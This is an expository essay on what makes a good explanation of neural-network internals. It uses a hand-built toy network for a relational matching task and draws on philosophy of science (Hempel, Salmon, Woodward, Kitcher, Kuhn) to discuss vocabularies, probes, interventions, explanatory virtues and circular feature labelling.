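# Criteria for Good Explanations of Neural-Network Internals

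## What is an explanatory vocabulary for a neural network, and why is it hard to choose one?

A neural network is a computer program that turns input numbers into output numbers through a long chain of simple arithmetic. Its designers choose the form of the arithmetic, but a training procedure sets most of the numbers in it, adjusting them a little at a time until the network gives the right outputs on a large set of examples. Language models and image classifiers are made this way, so their makers have working systems but no account of how those systems work. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, try to supply that account.

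An explanatory vocabulary is the set of entities and properties used to state an explanation. For a neural network, these could be single numbers inside it, patterns across many of those numbers, the steps of a procedure, or beliefs and goals. Researchers disagree about which to use, and the choice is hard because several vocabularies usually give accurate but partial explanations of the same network. This is easiest to see in a network small enough to print in full.

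### Two pairs of objects

In the hierarchical equality task, a subject sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the relation within each pair (same or different) is the same for both. The answer is "yes" for two diamonds followed by two smiling faces, since both pairs match. It is also "yes" for a diamond and a square followed by a smile and a frown, since both pairs differ. It is "no" for a diamond and a square followed by two smiles. The psychologist David Premack introduced the task in 1983, and it interests psychologists because it requires judging a relation between relations. According to Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, humans and chimpanzees can do the task, pigeons and other primates have not shown that they can, and two-year-olds need some symbolic help.

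Versions of the task for networks differ in how they code the objects. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) uses four numbers between −0.5 and 0.5 for each object, or sixteen in total. Geiger and colleagues use one number per object, and they wrote a network by hand that solves this smaller version. Let the first pair of objects be shapes (0 for a diamond, 1 for a square) and the second pair faces (0 for a frown, 1 for a smile), and call the four inputs x₁ to x₄.

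A few terms are needed to read the network. A neuron is a place in it that holds one number, and that number, on a given input, is the neuron's activation. A layer is a group of neurons that compute at the same stage; its activations together form a vector, an ordered list that one can also treat as a point in space. A weight multiplies one neuron's activation on its way to another neuron. Each neuron here adds up whatever reaches it and replaces a negative total with zero, an operation that engineers call ReLU. Between input and output lie two "hidden" layers of four neurons each, a₁ to a₄ and b₁ to b₄:

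- a₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), a₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), a₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), a₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)
- b₁ = ReLU(a₁ + a₂ − a₃ − a₄), b₂ = ReLU(a₃ + a₄ − a₁ − a₂), b₃ = ReLU(a₁ + a₂), b₄ = ReLU(a₃ + a₄)
- output = ReLU(b₁ + b₂ − 0.99b₃ − 0.99b₄)

An output of zero means "yes" and a positive output means "no". Counting the many weights that equal zero, there are 36 in all. The minus signs before 0.99 are essential. They appear in the general formula in *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a longer treatment of the same example, and with plus signs the network would answer "no" whenever both pairs differ. Four inputs cover the four possible situations:

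| Input (x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) | First hidden layer | Second hidden layer | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| two diamonds, two smiles (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | yes |
| two diamonds, smile and frown (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | no |
| diamond and square, two smiles (0, 1, 1, 1) | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | no |
| diamond and square, smile and frown (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | yes |

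### One network in five vocabularies

The network's equations already describe it in the first vocabulary, that of its weights. They list the weights and give the rule for combining them, so anyone could calculate the output for any input by hand.

An explanation in the vocabulary of neurons describes what makes each activation large. Neuron a₁ is active when x₁ exceeds x₂, and a₂ is active when x₂ exceeds x₁. Neurons a₃ and a₄ do the same for the faces. No single neuron in this layer represents a match between the faces. For example, a₃ is zero when the faces match, but also when the frown comes before the smile.

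An explanation in terms of neurons need not mention all of them. Researchers often narrow it to a circuit, a subset of a network's components and connections that they claim produces a given behaviour. Which components belong to the circuit depends on the behaviour being explained. When every object is a 0 or a 1, deleting b₃ and b₄ changes none of the sixteen possible answers, so a circuit for that behaviour needs only six of the eight hidden neurons. The other two matter when objects can take values between 0 and 1. Given a diamond, a square, a frown and a half-smile coded as 0.5, the full network correctly answers "yes", but the network without b₃ and b₄ answers "no".

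A layer's activations are a point in a space with one axis per neuron, but they can also be measured along other axes. A direction in this space is a line at any angle, and the value along it is a weighted sum of activations. Rotating the axes for a₃ and a₄ by 45 degrees gives two new axes. The value on the first is (a₃ + a₄)/√2, which equals |x₃ − x₄|/√2 and is therefore proportional to the size of the difference between the faces. The value on the second is (x₃ − x₄)/√2, whose sign shows which face has the smile. A zero on the first axis always means that the faces match, so a direction in this layer represents the match even though no single neuron does.

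With a trained network the change of axes matters more. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, trained a three-layer network on the task and looked for parts of it that behave like "the first pair matches" and "the second pair matches". In the first layer, the best rotated directions behaved as required in 100 per cent of tests. Groups of whole neurons reached 73 per cent at most, where guessing gives about 50. (How much such a success proves is a separate question, and a hard one.)

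The fourth description is an algorithm with three steps: compare the shapes, compare the faces, and compare the two results. It doesn't include any activations, but it is connected to the network because its second step gives "same" exactly when a₃ and a₄ are both zero. We can check this connection with an intervention, which means setting an internal quantity to a chosen value and observing what changes downstream. If we show the network two diamonds and two smiles and set a₃ to 1, its answer changes from "yes" to "no". The algorithm's answer would change in the same way if we replaced the result of its second step with "different".

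The fifth description is that the network, when it receives two smiles, represents that the two faces match. Geiger and colleagues give "represents" a fairly modest meaning. Some internal state must carry the information, the system must use that information for the task, and it must be possible for the state to be wrong. The pair a₃ and a₄ meets all three conditions. The intervention above produces such an error, because setting a₃ to 1 makes the network misrepresent two identical smiles as different and therefore answer incorrectly.

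People who talk this way often use the word "feature" for two things. It can mean a property that the network encodes, such as smiling, or the part of the activations that encodes it. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) attribute much confusion to this double use and recommend the philosophers' distinction between a representation's content (the property) and its vehicle (the activations that encode it). In a recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use "feature" for the vehicle. They define it as a geometric structure in activation space that both predicts a concept's presence and has a causal bearing on it.

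### What a full list of weights leaves out

In the philosophy of science, the explanandum is what someone wants explained, and the explanans is what they cite to explain it (the plurals are explananda and explanantia). Here, the explanandum is the network's "yes" to a diamond, a square, a smile and a frown. The 36 weights are a good explanans because they bring the last total to −1.98, which ReLU turns into zero, and zero means "yes".

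Another fact to explain is that swapping the two faces never changes the network's answer. With the list of weights, one can confirm this by running every case both ways, but that doesn't show why it is true. The answer stays the same because the second hidden layer receives a₃ and a₄ only as a sum, and a sum does not depend on order. This reason follows from the weights, as does everything else about the network's behaviour, but someone had to pick out a₃ + a₄ from the endless number of quantities one could compute from them. That sum is a direction, so giving the reason already requires a different vocabulary from the list of weights.

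Other questions are even harder to answer from the list, such as why a second network with quite different weights gives the same answers, or whether either network could handle arrows instead of faces. The first network's weights contain no information about the second network, and they determine how the first would handle arrows only once someone has specified how to encode arrows as numbers. The three-step algorithm at least gives us some idea of what to look for in both cases.

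The gap is much wider in a large network. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, observed that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that training leaves it with millions of weights. The code and weights completely describe every operation, yet Lillicrap and Kording knew nobody who felt they grasped how such a network tells a cat from a dog. They thought the field lacked an "intermediate language" that would let a programmer write a powerful network directly, without training. The three-step algorithm meets that standard for the toy network, since its makers wrote the weights to carry out exactly those steps. But if a network of the same design is trained instead, inspecting its weights gives "no insight into whether or not it implements the algorithm", according to *Causal Abstraction*.

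Lillicrap and Kording doubted that large networks have any short description. Three rules are enough for unbeatable tic-tac-toe, although the game can be played in 255,168 ways, but nobody has found a comparably short set of rules for Go. Much of what a capable network learns also consists of particular facts, such as that clowns often hold balloons, which no summary can shorten. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) cautiously argues that a satisfying account may not exist for every network, but that there should be some description more compressed than a list of all weights and activity values. This is compatible with Lillicrap and Kording's doubt, since a description could be shorter than that list and still be long. Their doubt also applies mainly to explaining everything a network does at once. Most people who ask for an explanation want to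 know about one behaviour, and most of the facts the network has learned may be irrelevant to it.

### Unlimited access, and too many descriptions

Neuroscientists can reasonably blame some of their difficulties on poor access to the brain. Geiger, Harding and Icard ask what would be left to do if they could record all neural activity and alter it with perfect precision, and they agree with many earlier authors that good explanations would still be far off. Researchers already have this kind of access to artificial neural networks. They can read every activation on any input, overwrite it and run the network again, limited only by computing time. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe this degree of access and control as "simply not possible in biological systems". The difficulty of explaining networks therefore doesn't come from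 a shortage of data about them.

If anything, researchers can find too many quantities in a network's internal states. A quantity is recoverable if some function can compute it from those states, whether or not the network uses it. Researchers usually show this with a probe, a small model trained to read a property off a network's activations. Suppose someone trains a probe on the first hidden layer of the toy network to tell which of two different faces is smiling. The probe can score perfectly, because the sign of a₃ − a₄ shows which face it is. But the next layer receives only the sum of a₃ and a₄, so swapping their values makes the probe pick the wrong face without ever changing the network's answer. The smiling face's position is therefore recoverable but plays no part in explaining what the network does.

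The same gap appears in real systems. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. Some language models encode linguistic properties that their task does not require. In human vision, researchers can decode an object's category from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise it. Interventions help to rule out such cases, but they do not single out one description, because the intervention on a₃ supports all four of the neuron, direction, algorithm and representation descriptions.

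The way engineers build networks has not settled which vocabulary to use. Whole layers are few and easy to search, but they mix so many functions that Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) say in *The Quest for the Right Mediator* that they have little explanatory power. Single neurons are precise, but in large networks they are often polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated things. Mueller and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a neuron that responds to capitalised words, animal names and one-digit numbers. Directions can avoid this problem, but there are infinitely many of them, so nobody can check them all, and finding a good one generally requires learning coefficients that are not part of the original network.

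A popular way to find directions is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a model that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers train it to reproduce the activations with as few entries as possible, in the hope that each entry will correspond to one recognisable property. The rewritten activations lose some of the original information. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test on OpenAI's GPT-4 that used a dictionary of 16 million entries. When the rewritten activations replaced the real ones, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. The entries also vary with the data and dictionary size that the researcher picks, so a researcher who uses an SAE still has to choose a vocabulary.

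Researchers disagree about whether a right choice exists. Sharkey and colleagues write of carving a network "at its joints", which suggests that it has natural parts to discover. Williams and colleagues think this is an unexamined assumption. Biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without asking which level is the true one, and in their view different aims, such as controlling a network's outputs or detecting deception, may call for different ways of dividing it up. Hu and colleagues propose treating the choice as a hypothesis and testing it against the levels above and below. Pluralists such as Williams and colleagues seem right that no vocabulary has to be best for every purpose, but some are still better than others for a given purpose. For example, if the aim is to explain why the order of the faces makes no difference to the network, an account in terms of a₃ + a₄ is plainly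 better than one in terms of a₃ − a₄, though both quantities are equally recoverable.

Such verdicts need grounds other than more measurement, and philosophers of science offer four criteria that apply here. An explanation should not be circular, so it has to do more than rename the behaviour it explains. It should be testable, so that some possible result of an experiment on the network would count against it. If two explanations do equally well in other respects, the simpler one is preferable, although there is more than one way to measure simplicity. An explanation should also be general enough to hold for inputs, and perhaps for whole networks, that nobody had examined when it was proposed.

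## What do philosophers of science ask of a good explanation?

Most of the modern debate about explanation starts from Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*. They held that we explain an event by showing that, given the facts and the laws of nature, it was to be expected. Their first example is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury drops briefly and then rises. It drops because the glass warms first and expands, which leaves more room inside, and it rises once the heat reaches the mercury, which expands more than glass does. The drop and the rise follow from particular facts (the tube is glass, the water is hot) combined with general laws about how the two materials expand and how slowly glass conducts heat.

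Hempel and Oppenheim set four conditions for an explanation. The explanandum (the statement of what is to be explained) must follow logically from the explanans (the statements that explain it). The explanans must include a general law that the derivation needs, be testable by experiment or observation, and be true. Philosophers call this the deductive-nomological model, "nomological" meaning roughly "lawful". On this view, explanation and prediction have the same logical form, since anyone who had the explanans early enough could have predicted the event.

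Neural networks seem to fit Hempel's model very well. In the toy network, the four inputs are the particular facts, the equations serve as the laws, and the answer follows by arithmetic. Equations true of a single artefact may not be laws of nature, but Hempel never found a satisfactory definition of a law, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* points out that biologists and economists explain things with generalisations that have exceptions and a narrow scope. The more serious problem is that the model counts too many things as explanations.

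### The flagpole

Suppose a ten-metre flagpole stands on level ground and the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon. Because light travels in straight lines, the shadow's length is the pole's height divided by the tangent of the sun's angle, which gives ten metres. This derivation meets all four conditions and explains the shadow's length. We can also derive the pole's height by multiplying the shadow's length by the same tangent. That derivation meets the four conditions too, but hardly anyone would say that the pole is ten metres high because its shadow is ten metres long.

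The example comes from the philosopher Sylvain Bromberger. Salmon (1989), in *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation*, gives the usual diagnosis, which is that the pole causes the shadow but not the reverse. He adds that a sharp drop in a barometer's reading may let us predict a storm but doesn't explain it, because atmospheric conditions cause both the drop and the storm.

Showing that a property can be recovered from a network need not show what caused what, just as a surveyor can calculate a height exactly from a shadow that did not cause it. In the toy network b₃ equals a₁ + a₂, so we can calculate that sum perfectly from b₃, but b₃ comes later and cannot explain it. Other values in the network are like a barometer, which predicts a storm without causing it. On the sixteen inputs made of zeros and ones, b₃ + b₄ is 1 whenever the answer is "no", and 0 or 2 whenever it is "yes". A probe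 that can single out the middle value would therefore predict every answer. Yet both neurons have negative weights on the output, so they can only push it towards "yes" and cannot produce a "no". Their values correlate with the answer because the neurons and the answer all depend on the first hidden layer.

A different kind of counterexample concerns John Jones, a man who regularly takes birth control pills. No man who does so gets pregnant, so it follows that Jones will not get pregnant, but the pills are irrelevant. Salmon commented that irrelevancies are "harmless in arguments but fatal in explanations". A derivation of one of the toy network's sixteen answers that cites b₃ and b₄ has the same fault, since the circuit for those answers does not include them.

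### Mechanisms and interventions

Salmon proposed that explaining an event means tracing the physical processes that led to it. A real causal process can carry a mark. If you scuff a baseball, the scuff travels with it, whereas a dent in a moving shadow disappears unless something keeps making it. This handles the flagpole case but not the case of Jones, whose body does absorb the pills. In Christopher Hitchcock's billiards example, a cue ball carries both momentum and a smudge of chalk into a collision. Only the momentum explains where the balls go, but tracing the process doesn't tell us which of the two matters. In a network, every activation belongs to some chain of calculation that starts at the input, so a complete trace has the same defect on a much larger scale.

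A complete trace can also omit part of an explanation. A record of the path of each of the 6 × 10²³ molecules in an expanding gas would be correct, but it wouldn't show that countless other paths lead to the same final pressure, which is a large part of why the gas reaches it.

A mechanism consists of parts whose activities and organisation produce a phenomenon. Carl Craver, a philosopher of neuroscience, proposed a stricter test of which parts are relevant. A part belongs to the mechanism if changing it changes what the whole does, and if making the whole perform its task changes the part. *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence* (Thompson, 2021) also quotes Craver's view that the feeling of having understood something is "at best an unreliable indicator" of how good an explanation is. This warning is especially relevant to neural networks, because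 researchers can usually find a plausible explanation of what a network does.

James Woodward, in *Making Things Happen* (2003), based his account on interventions. He argued that a good explanation enables us to answer "what-if-things-had-been-different questions". If we cut two metres off the flagpole, the shadow shortens by two metres. If we shorten the shadow with a lamp, the pole stays the same. Wiping the chalk off the cue ball doesn't change the collision. We can apply the same method to the toy network's second layer. Given two diamonds, a smile and a frown, the network outputs "no". Setting b₄ to zero doesn't change the output, but setting b₂ to zero changes it to "yes", so b₂ helps explain the output and b₄ doesn't.

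This account is closest to what interpretability researchers do, and it gives the clearest reason why recoverability isn't enough. But it gives little reason to prefer a short explanation to a long one. The toy network's equations are enough to answer every what-if question about its neurons, so the three-step algorithm cannot do better by this standard.

### Unification and context

Philip Kitcher's account does favour the algorithm. He holds that science explains by deriving many different facts from a few patterns of argument, which should be strict enough that they can't be made to fit just anything. "Compare each pair, then compare the results" is one such pattern, and it covers every input to the toy network.

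Kitcher thought that unification could show why a shadow's length doesn't explain a flagpole's height, without any prior notion of cause. We already explain the sizes of things by how they came into being and what happened to them afterwards. Adding a pattern that derives sizes from shadows would give us no new conclusions, and replacing the existing pattern with it would lose many, since plenty of objects cast no useful shadow. Eric Barnes objected that this doesn't work in general. Newton's laws let us derive the planets' future positions from their present ones, and their present positions from their future ones. The two sets of derivations are equally unified, but we think only the first explains.

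The same distinction applies to neural networks. In the toy network, many inputs give "yes", so one can calculate the answer from the input but not the input from the answer, and Kitcher's test picks the right direction. Engineers also build invertible networks, in which either can be calculated from the other. Barnes's objection applies to these, and one needs an intervention to tell the directions apart. Unification therefore seems to be a good reason to prefer one causal explanation to another, but a poor substitute for causation.

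Bas van Fraassen drew a more radical lesson from a variant of the flagpole example. In it, someone designs a tower to cast a shadow of a certain length, so the shadow seems to explain the height after all. Van Fraassen concluded that an explanation is an answer to a why-question, and that context determines the contrast (why this rather than what?) and the kind of information that counts as relevant. Kitcher and Salmon replied that the designer's wish for the shadow, which came before the tower, explains the height. They also objected that van Fraassen put no limits on relevance, so the position of the planets could "explain" the date of someone's death.

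The toy network contains a case like the tower example. Its makers gave b₃ and b₄ weights of −0.99 so that the network would give the right answer when both pairs differ. That earlier aim explains the weights, although the output seems to. In a trained network, errors on earlier examples explain the weights instead. Van Fraassen was right that "Why does the network have this weight?" and "Why did it give this answer?" call for different information. But once someone has fixed the question, which facts answer it no longer depends on anyone's interests.

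### Choosing between rival explanations

Two explanations can both describe causes and still conflict. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) begins with two teams that studied networks trained on the same algorithmic task and proposed incompatible mechanisms for what appeared to be the same model. Choosing between such explanations requires what philosophers call explanatory virtues, which are properties of an explanation that give a reason to prefer it.

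The historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn gives the best-known list of criteria in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* (1977). He says a good theory should be accurate, meaning that its consequences agree with existing observations. It should be consistent, both with itself and with other accepted theories. It should have broad scope, reaching well beyond what it was first meant to explain. It should be simple, bringing order to phenomena that would otherwise look unconnected. It should also be fruitful, revealing new phenomena or new relations between known ones.

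Kuhn thought that all scientists share these criteria but that the criteria still don't settle which theory to choose. His main case is Copernicus against Ptolemy. The two systems were equally accurate until Kepler revised the Copernican one, more than sixty years after Copernicus's death. Consistency favoured Ptolemy, because the physics of the time used a stationary Earth to explain things like falling stones and water pumps. Calculating where a planet would be on a given night took about as much labour in either system, so simplicity favoured Copernicus only in explaining the general pattern of the planets' motions, including why they sometimes appear to go backwards. For that he needed one circle per planet, and Ptolemy needed two.

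So two astronomers could accept the whole list and reasonably disagree, because they understood a criterion differently or gave it a different weight. For this reason Kuhn called the criteria values, which influence a choice without dictating it. Samir Okasha has since argued that the problem is worse than Kuhn thought. *Objectivity, ambiguity and theory choice* recounts how Okasha adapted the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting. If rival theories are ranked separately on each virtue, no rule that meets certain reasonable conditions can combine those rankings into an overall ranking.

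The word "values" has also drawn objections. According to *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values*, it suggests that scientists can choose their criteria freely without anyone being wrong. Sankey, in *Realism and the Epistemic Objectivity of Science*, argues that Kuhn gave the values no grounding in knowledge, and defends the view that good methods reliably lead to the truth.

### Signs of truth, or only of usefulness?

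Van Fraassen held that science aims at theories that are right about everything observable, and that accepting a theory involves believing no more than that. On his view, explanatory power and simplicity are "pragmatic" virtues, which give us reasons to use a theory but no further reason to believe it.

Defenders of inference to the best explanation take the first view. Peter Lipton, the most prominent of them, distinguished the "loveliest" explanation, which would provide the most understanding if true, from the "likeliest". He argued that scientists use loveliness as a guide to likeliness. Van Fraassen objected that the best explanation anyone has thought of may be the best of a bad lot. Lipton answered that scientists can rank theories reliably only if their background beliefs are roughly true, in which case the theories are unlikely to all be bad.

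Simplicity is the hardest virtue to defend as a sign of truth. Thompson quotes the objection that a fixed preference for simple theories cannot track a complex truth, just as a thermometer stuck at zero cannot track the temperature. The objection seems fair against anyone who prefers simple theories on every subject, but it is weaker where we have independent reason to expect the truth to be simple.

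Researchers can read every activation in a neural network, so very little in it is unobservable in van Fraassen's sense, and even a follower of his could believe a claim about what an intervention would do. The remaining dispute is over whether some quantities are working parts of the network while others can merely be computed from it. Lipton's detective would face a similar problem if every suspect had been in the room, since he would know who was present but not who committed the crime.

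### Ayonrinde and Jaburi's framework

Ayonrinde and Jaburi side firmly with Lipton. They define explanatory virtues as properties that reliably indicate truth, and they distinguish them from "explanatory values", which are whatever researchers happen to prize. Before any virtue comes into play, an explanation must meet four conditions to count as a valid one in mechanistic interpretability. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a companion paper, set out these conditions by contrast with what they exclude:

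| Condition | What the explanation must do | What fails |
|---|---|---|
| Model-level | Concern the network itself | An account of the prompts, sampling method or tools around it |
| Ontic | Refer to real entities in the network | A useful idealisation that matches nothing inside |
| Causal-mechanistic | Go step by step from cause to effect without gaps | A correlation, a purpose or a general law on its own |
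| Falsifiable | Make predictions that a test could contradict | An account that fits any result |

The causal-mechanistic condition rules out explaining the flagpole's height by deriving it from its shadow. It also restricts the choice of vocabulary, because it excludes explanations that cite only what a network is "for". David Chalmers's project of propositional interpretability aims to describe AI systems by attitudes such as belief and desire. Ayonrinde and Jaburi allow that it may be useful but do not classify it as mechanistic. The ontic condition is harder to apply. Both a₃ + a₄ and a₃ − a₄ are real in the sense that anyone can compute them, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that there may be no clear test of which features are real.

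The virtues come from four sources. A Bayesian account supplies accuracy (how probable the explanation makes the data), precision (how much it rules out) and the explanation's probability before the data came in. The second source is Kuhn's five values. The third is the physicist David Deutsch's idea that a good explanation is hard to vary, meaning that one can't alter its details without spoiling it, paired with Karl Popper's demand for falsifiability. The fourth is Hempel and Oppenheim's account, which required explanations to appeal to laws, though here that appeal is a merit and not a requirement.

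Ayonrinde and Jaburi rank simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary highest. They define fruitfulness more narrowly than Kuhn, who wanted a theory to lead scientists to new phenomena. They measure it by the probability that an explanation assigns to data nobody had when it was proposed. Machine-learning researchers would call this performance on a held-out test set.

### Do the virtues indicate truth about a network?

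Ayonrinde and Jaburi mostly refer readers to the philosopher Samuel Schindler for the claim that these virtues indicate truth. An appendix to their paper contains an awkward case for that claim. Every network has a "straightforward explanation" for every input, their term for the complete record of the network's calculations on that input. This record meets all four validity conditions and is as certain as an explanation can be, since it amounts to a proof that the input gives the output. Yet they judge that it lacks all three of the leading virtues and is a bad explanation.

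This doesn't refute Ayonrinde and Jaburi, because a reliable sign of truth can miss some truths. But everyone who rejects the record does so because it is long and doesn't help them, not because they fear it is false. Van Fraassen called this sort of reason pragmatic. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's verdict on fruitfulness is also doubtful. A record of one input predicts nothing about the next, but the weights behind it predict the output for every input, which would earn a perfect score under their formula. They count the record as accurate because it represents the whole model, and the same reasoning seems to apply to fruitfulness.

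Simplicity is misleading in the toy network. The account without b₃ and b₄ looks better to a researcher who has tested it only on zeros and ones, because it is simpler and fits just as well. But a prediction about a new input, the half-smile, shows that the account is wrong. Fruitfulness is therefore a better guide to the truth than simplicity in this case.

Simplicity may be a better guide to networks that have learned a general rule. The companion paper argues that a network can succeed on new data only by picking up regularities in its training data, and regularities are what make a short description possible. That is an independent reason to expect a simple explanation, a reason we don't have in the case of the stuck thermometer. But as Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge, some networks memorise their answers or rely on a collection of faulty rules of thumb, and a short, elegant account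 of those networks is probably false.

They defend fruitfulness with Hilary Putnam's "no miracles" argument, which holds that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not roughly true. They first apply it to networks, arguing that a network that predicts well probably has internal states that correspond to things in the world. They then apply it to researchers' explanations. If an explanation correctly predicts the activations at each layer, and those activations also behave as representations when researchers intervene on them, it probably matches how the network works. The intervention condition is essential because something can predict well without explaining, as the length of a shadow predicts the height of a pole. With that condition, the argument is fairly strong, but it supports only fruitfulness.

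The companion paper also holds that the best explanation depends on which concepts its readers already have and what they want to do with it. Someone who has to guarantee a network's safety needs more detail than someone who wants to steer it roughly. This is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that the virtues are purely signs of truth, because the network works the same way no matter who reads the explanation.

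Researchers could settle part of the question by experiment, which is rarely possible elsewhere in science because nobody can look up, for example, the true laws of physics to check whether the simpler theory was right. One team could write a network by hand, as Geiger and colleagues did, and keep its algorithm secret from a second team. The second team would rank possible explanations by their virtues, and the first would check whether the top-ranked one is correct. If it is, that would justify trusting the virtues for networks of that kind, though a large language model might be too different for the result to apply.

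## When does an explanation only restate what it explains?

Comparing explanations by their virtues makes sense only if each explains something. Molière's comedy *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673) contains the standard example of one that doesn't. In a mock examination, doctors ask a medical candidate why opium puts people to sleep. The candidate answers that opium has a "dormitive virtue", meaning a power to cause sleep, and the doctors applaud.

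Philosophers of the period made the same complaint seriously. Locke wrote that explaining digestion by a digestive faculty amounts to saying that something able to digest does the digesting. Joseph Glanvill called the claim that fire burns because of its heat "an empty dry return to the Question". Taylor's *A Dormitive Virtue Puzzle* collects these objections and shows how the two main ones work together. If the dormitive virtue is just opium's tendency to put people to sleep, the explanation is circular. If it is something else in the opium, it is mysterious, because the sleep is the only evidence for it. A modern explanation avoids both problems: opium contains morphine, which resembles certain peptides the body makes and so binds to the same receptors in the brain. Chemists can detect morphine without relying on its effect on sleep.

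### A negative review

Suppose a language model reads "I thought this movie was horrible, I hated it. Conclusion: This movie is" and continues with "terrible". A researcher explains that the model wrote a negative review because its negative-sentiment direction was active. If "negative-sentiment direction" only means "whatever in the model makes it write negative reviews", the researcher has only said that something in the model made it write a negative review.

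But the researcher may mean more than that. The prompt follows a template from *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* by Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023). They found that removing a single direction destroyed 76 per cent of a model's above-chance accuracy at classifying real film reviews. The fact that a model writes negative reviews doesn't imply that one direction controls this, because the causes could have been spread over thousands of small quantities. Removing one direction would then have made hardly any difference. Taylor makes a similar point about opium, which is that even from the candidate's answer we learn to look for the cause in the opium and not in the sleepers or their surroundings.

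A claim such as "this direction controls sentiment" can be false, and how far it holds varies from model to model. Radwan (2026), in *Nine Emotion Centroids*, looked for a positive-negative direction without using sentiment labels. The method averages a model's activations over about 50 short paragraphs for each of nine categories (eight emotions, such as joy and disgust, and a neutral one), then finds the direction along which the nine averages differ most. Removing that direction from Qwen3-8B cut its accuracy on film reviews from 88 per cent to 50, no better than guessing. In Llama-3-8B, accuracy fell only from 88 to 82. Removing random directions lowered accuracy by less than one point on average in every model, so disturbing the activations does not by itself explain the larger drops. The claim is therefore mostly wrong for Llama, though some other direction might do better. Radwan also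 tried adding the direction while models were writing, which shifted the sentiment of the text in Llama and Mistral models but not in Qwen or Gemma models. A direction that a model needs for judging sentiment may therefore be no use for controlling the sentiment of what it writes.

Even when the claim is true, it locates the cause without explaining how it works. Tigges and colleagues went further by tracing a circuit of nine attention heads in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. Attention heads are components that move information from one word's position to another's. Some of the nine read the sentiment of words like "horrible" and "hated" and copy it to the final "movie". Others read from all three positions when the model chooses its next word. When the model classified real reviews, removing the direction at commas alone caused nearly half of the 76 per cent loss, although a comma has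 no sentiment of its own. Nobody could have worked that out from the fact that the model writes negative reviews. Such details add to the explanation, just as identifying morphine adds to the claim that opium has a dormitive virtue.

### Three ways to argue in a circle

Explanations usually become circular through the way researchers name a component, check a label or search for a variable. This is harder to notice than defining a direction as "whatever causes the behaviour", which is rare.

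A common way to name a component is to calculate which words it makes the model more likely to write. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) reports this calculation for directions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The "desperate" direction promotes the words "desperate", "urgent" and "bankrupt". If the direction had been named from that list, it would explain nothing to say that the model wrote "urgent" because its "desperate" direction was active.

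Evidence about when the component becomes active breaks this circle if it is gathered without looking at the output. Sofroniew and colleagues had the model write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, and derived a direction for each emotion from the model's activations on those stories. They then confirmed that the directions responded to the right emotions in unrelated documents. When they changed only the number in "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain", from safe doses to dangerous ones, the activations of the emotion directions changed too. Testing a different kind of output also helps. When the model chose between pairs of activities, adding the "blissful" direction on an activity made the model more likely to pick it, and adding "hostile" made it less likely. The story task did not ask the model to choose between activities, so the directions' names don't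 simply restate this result.

Labels can also go wrong when researchers use the same examples to write and check them. According to Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, researchers usually collect the passages that activate a neuron most strongly and ask a language model what they have in common. A label such as "references to the 1980s" will then fit those passages because the language model wrote it to fit them.

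Statisticians call this circular analysis, or "double dipping". *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives the example of a group of brain cells whose average firing rate does not change after some treatment. When the researchers divide the cells by how active they were at the start, the quiet ones seem to have become more active. Chance alone can produce this pattern, because a cell that happens to be quiet at one measurement will usually be less quiet at the next.

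The remedy is to test the label on new passages, including some where it predicts that the neuron will stay inactive. In one widely used test, a second language model receives only the label and the new text, and predicts the activations. When researchers labelled all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, only about 1,000 labels scored 0.8 or more out of 1. Feldhus and Kopf warn that even a high score may partly reflect the second model's skill at spotting patterns. Still, the low scores show that a label can fail this test, though it would be unlikely to fail on the passages it was based on.

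When Radwan applied the nine-emotion method to recordings of brain activity, joy and fear both scored high on the resulting direction, so the direction looks more like excitement than positivity. A researcher who saw only the joyful recordings might have called it a "positive emotion" direction. That label would have been wrong, because the direction separated pleasant from unpleasant recordings barely better than guessing.

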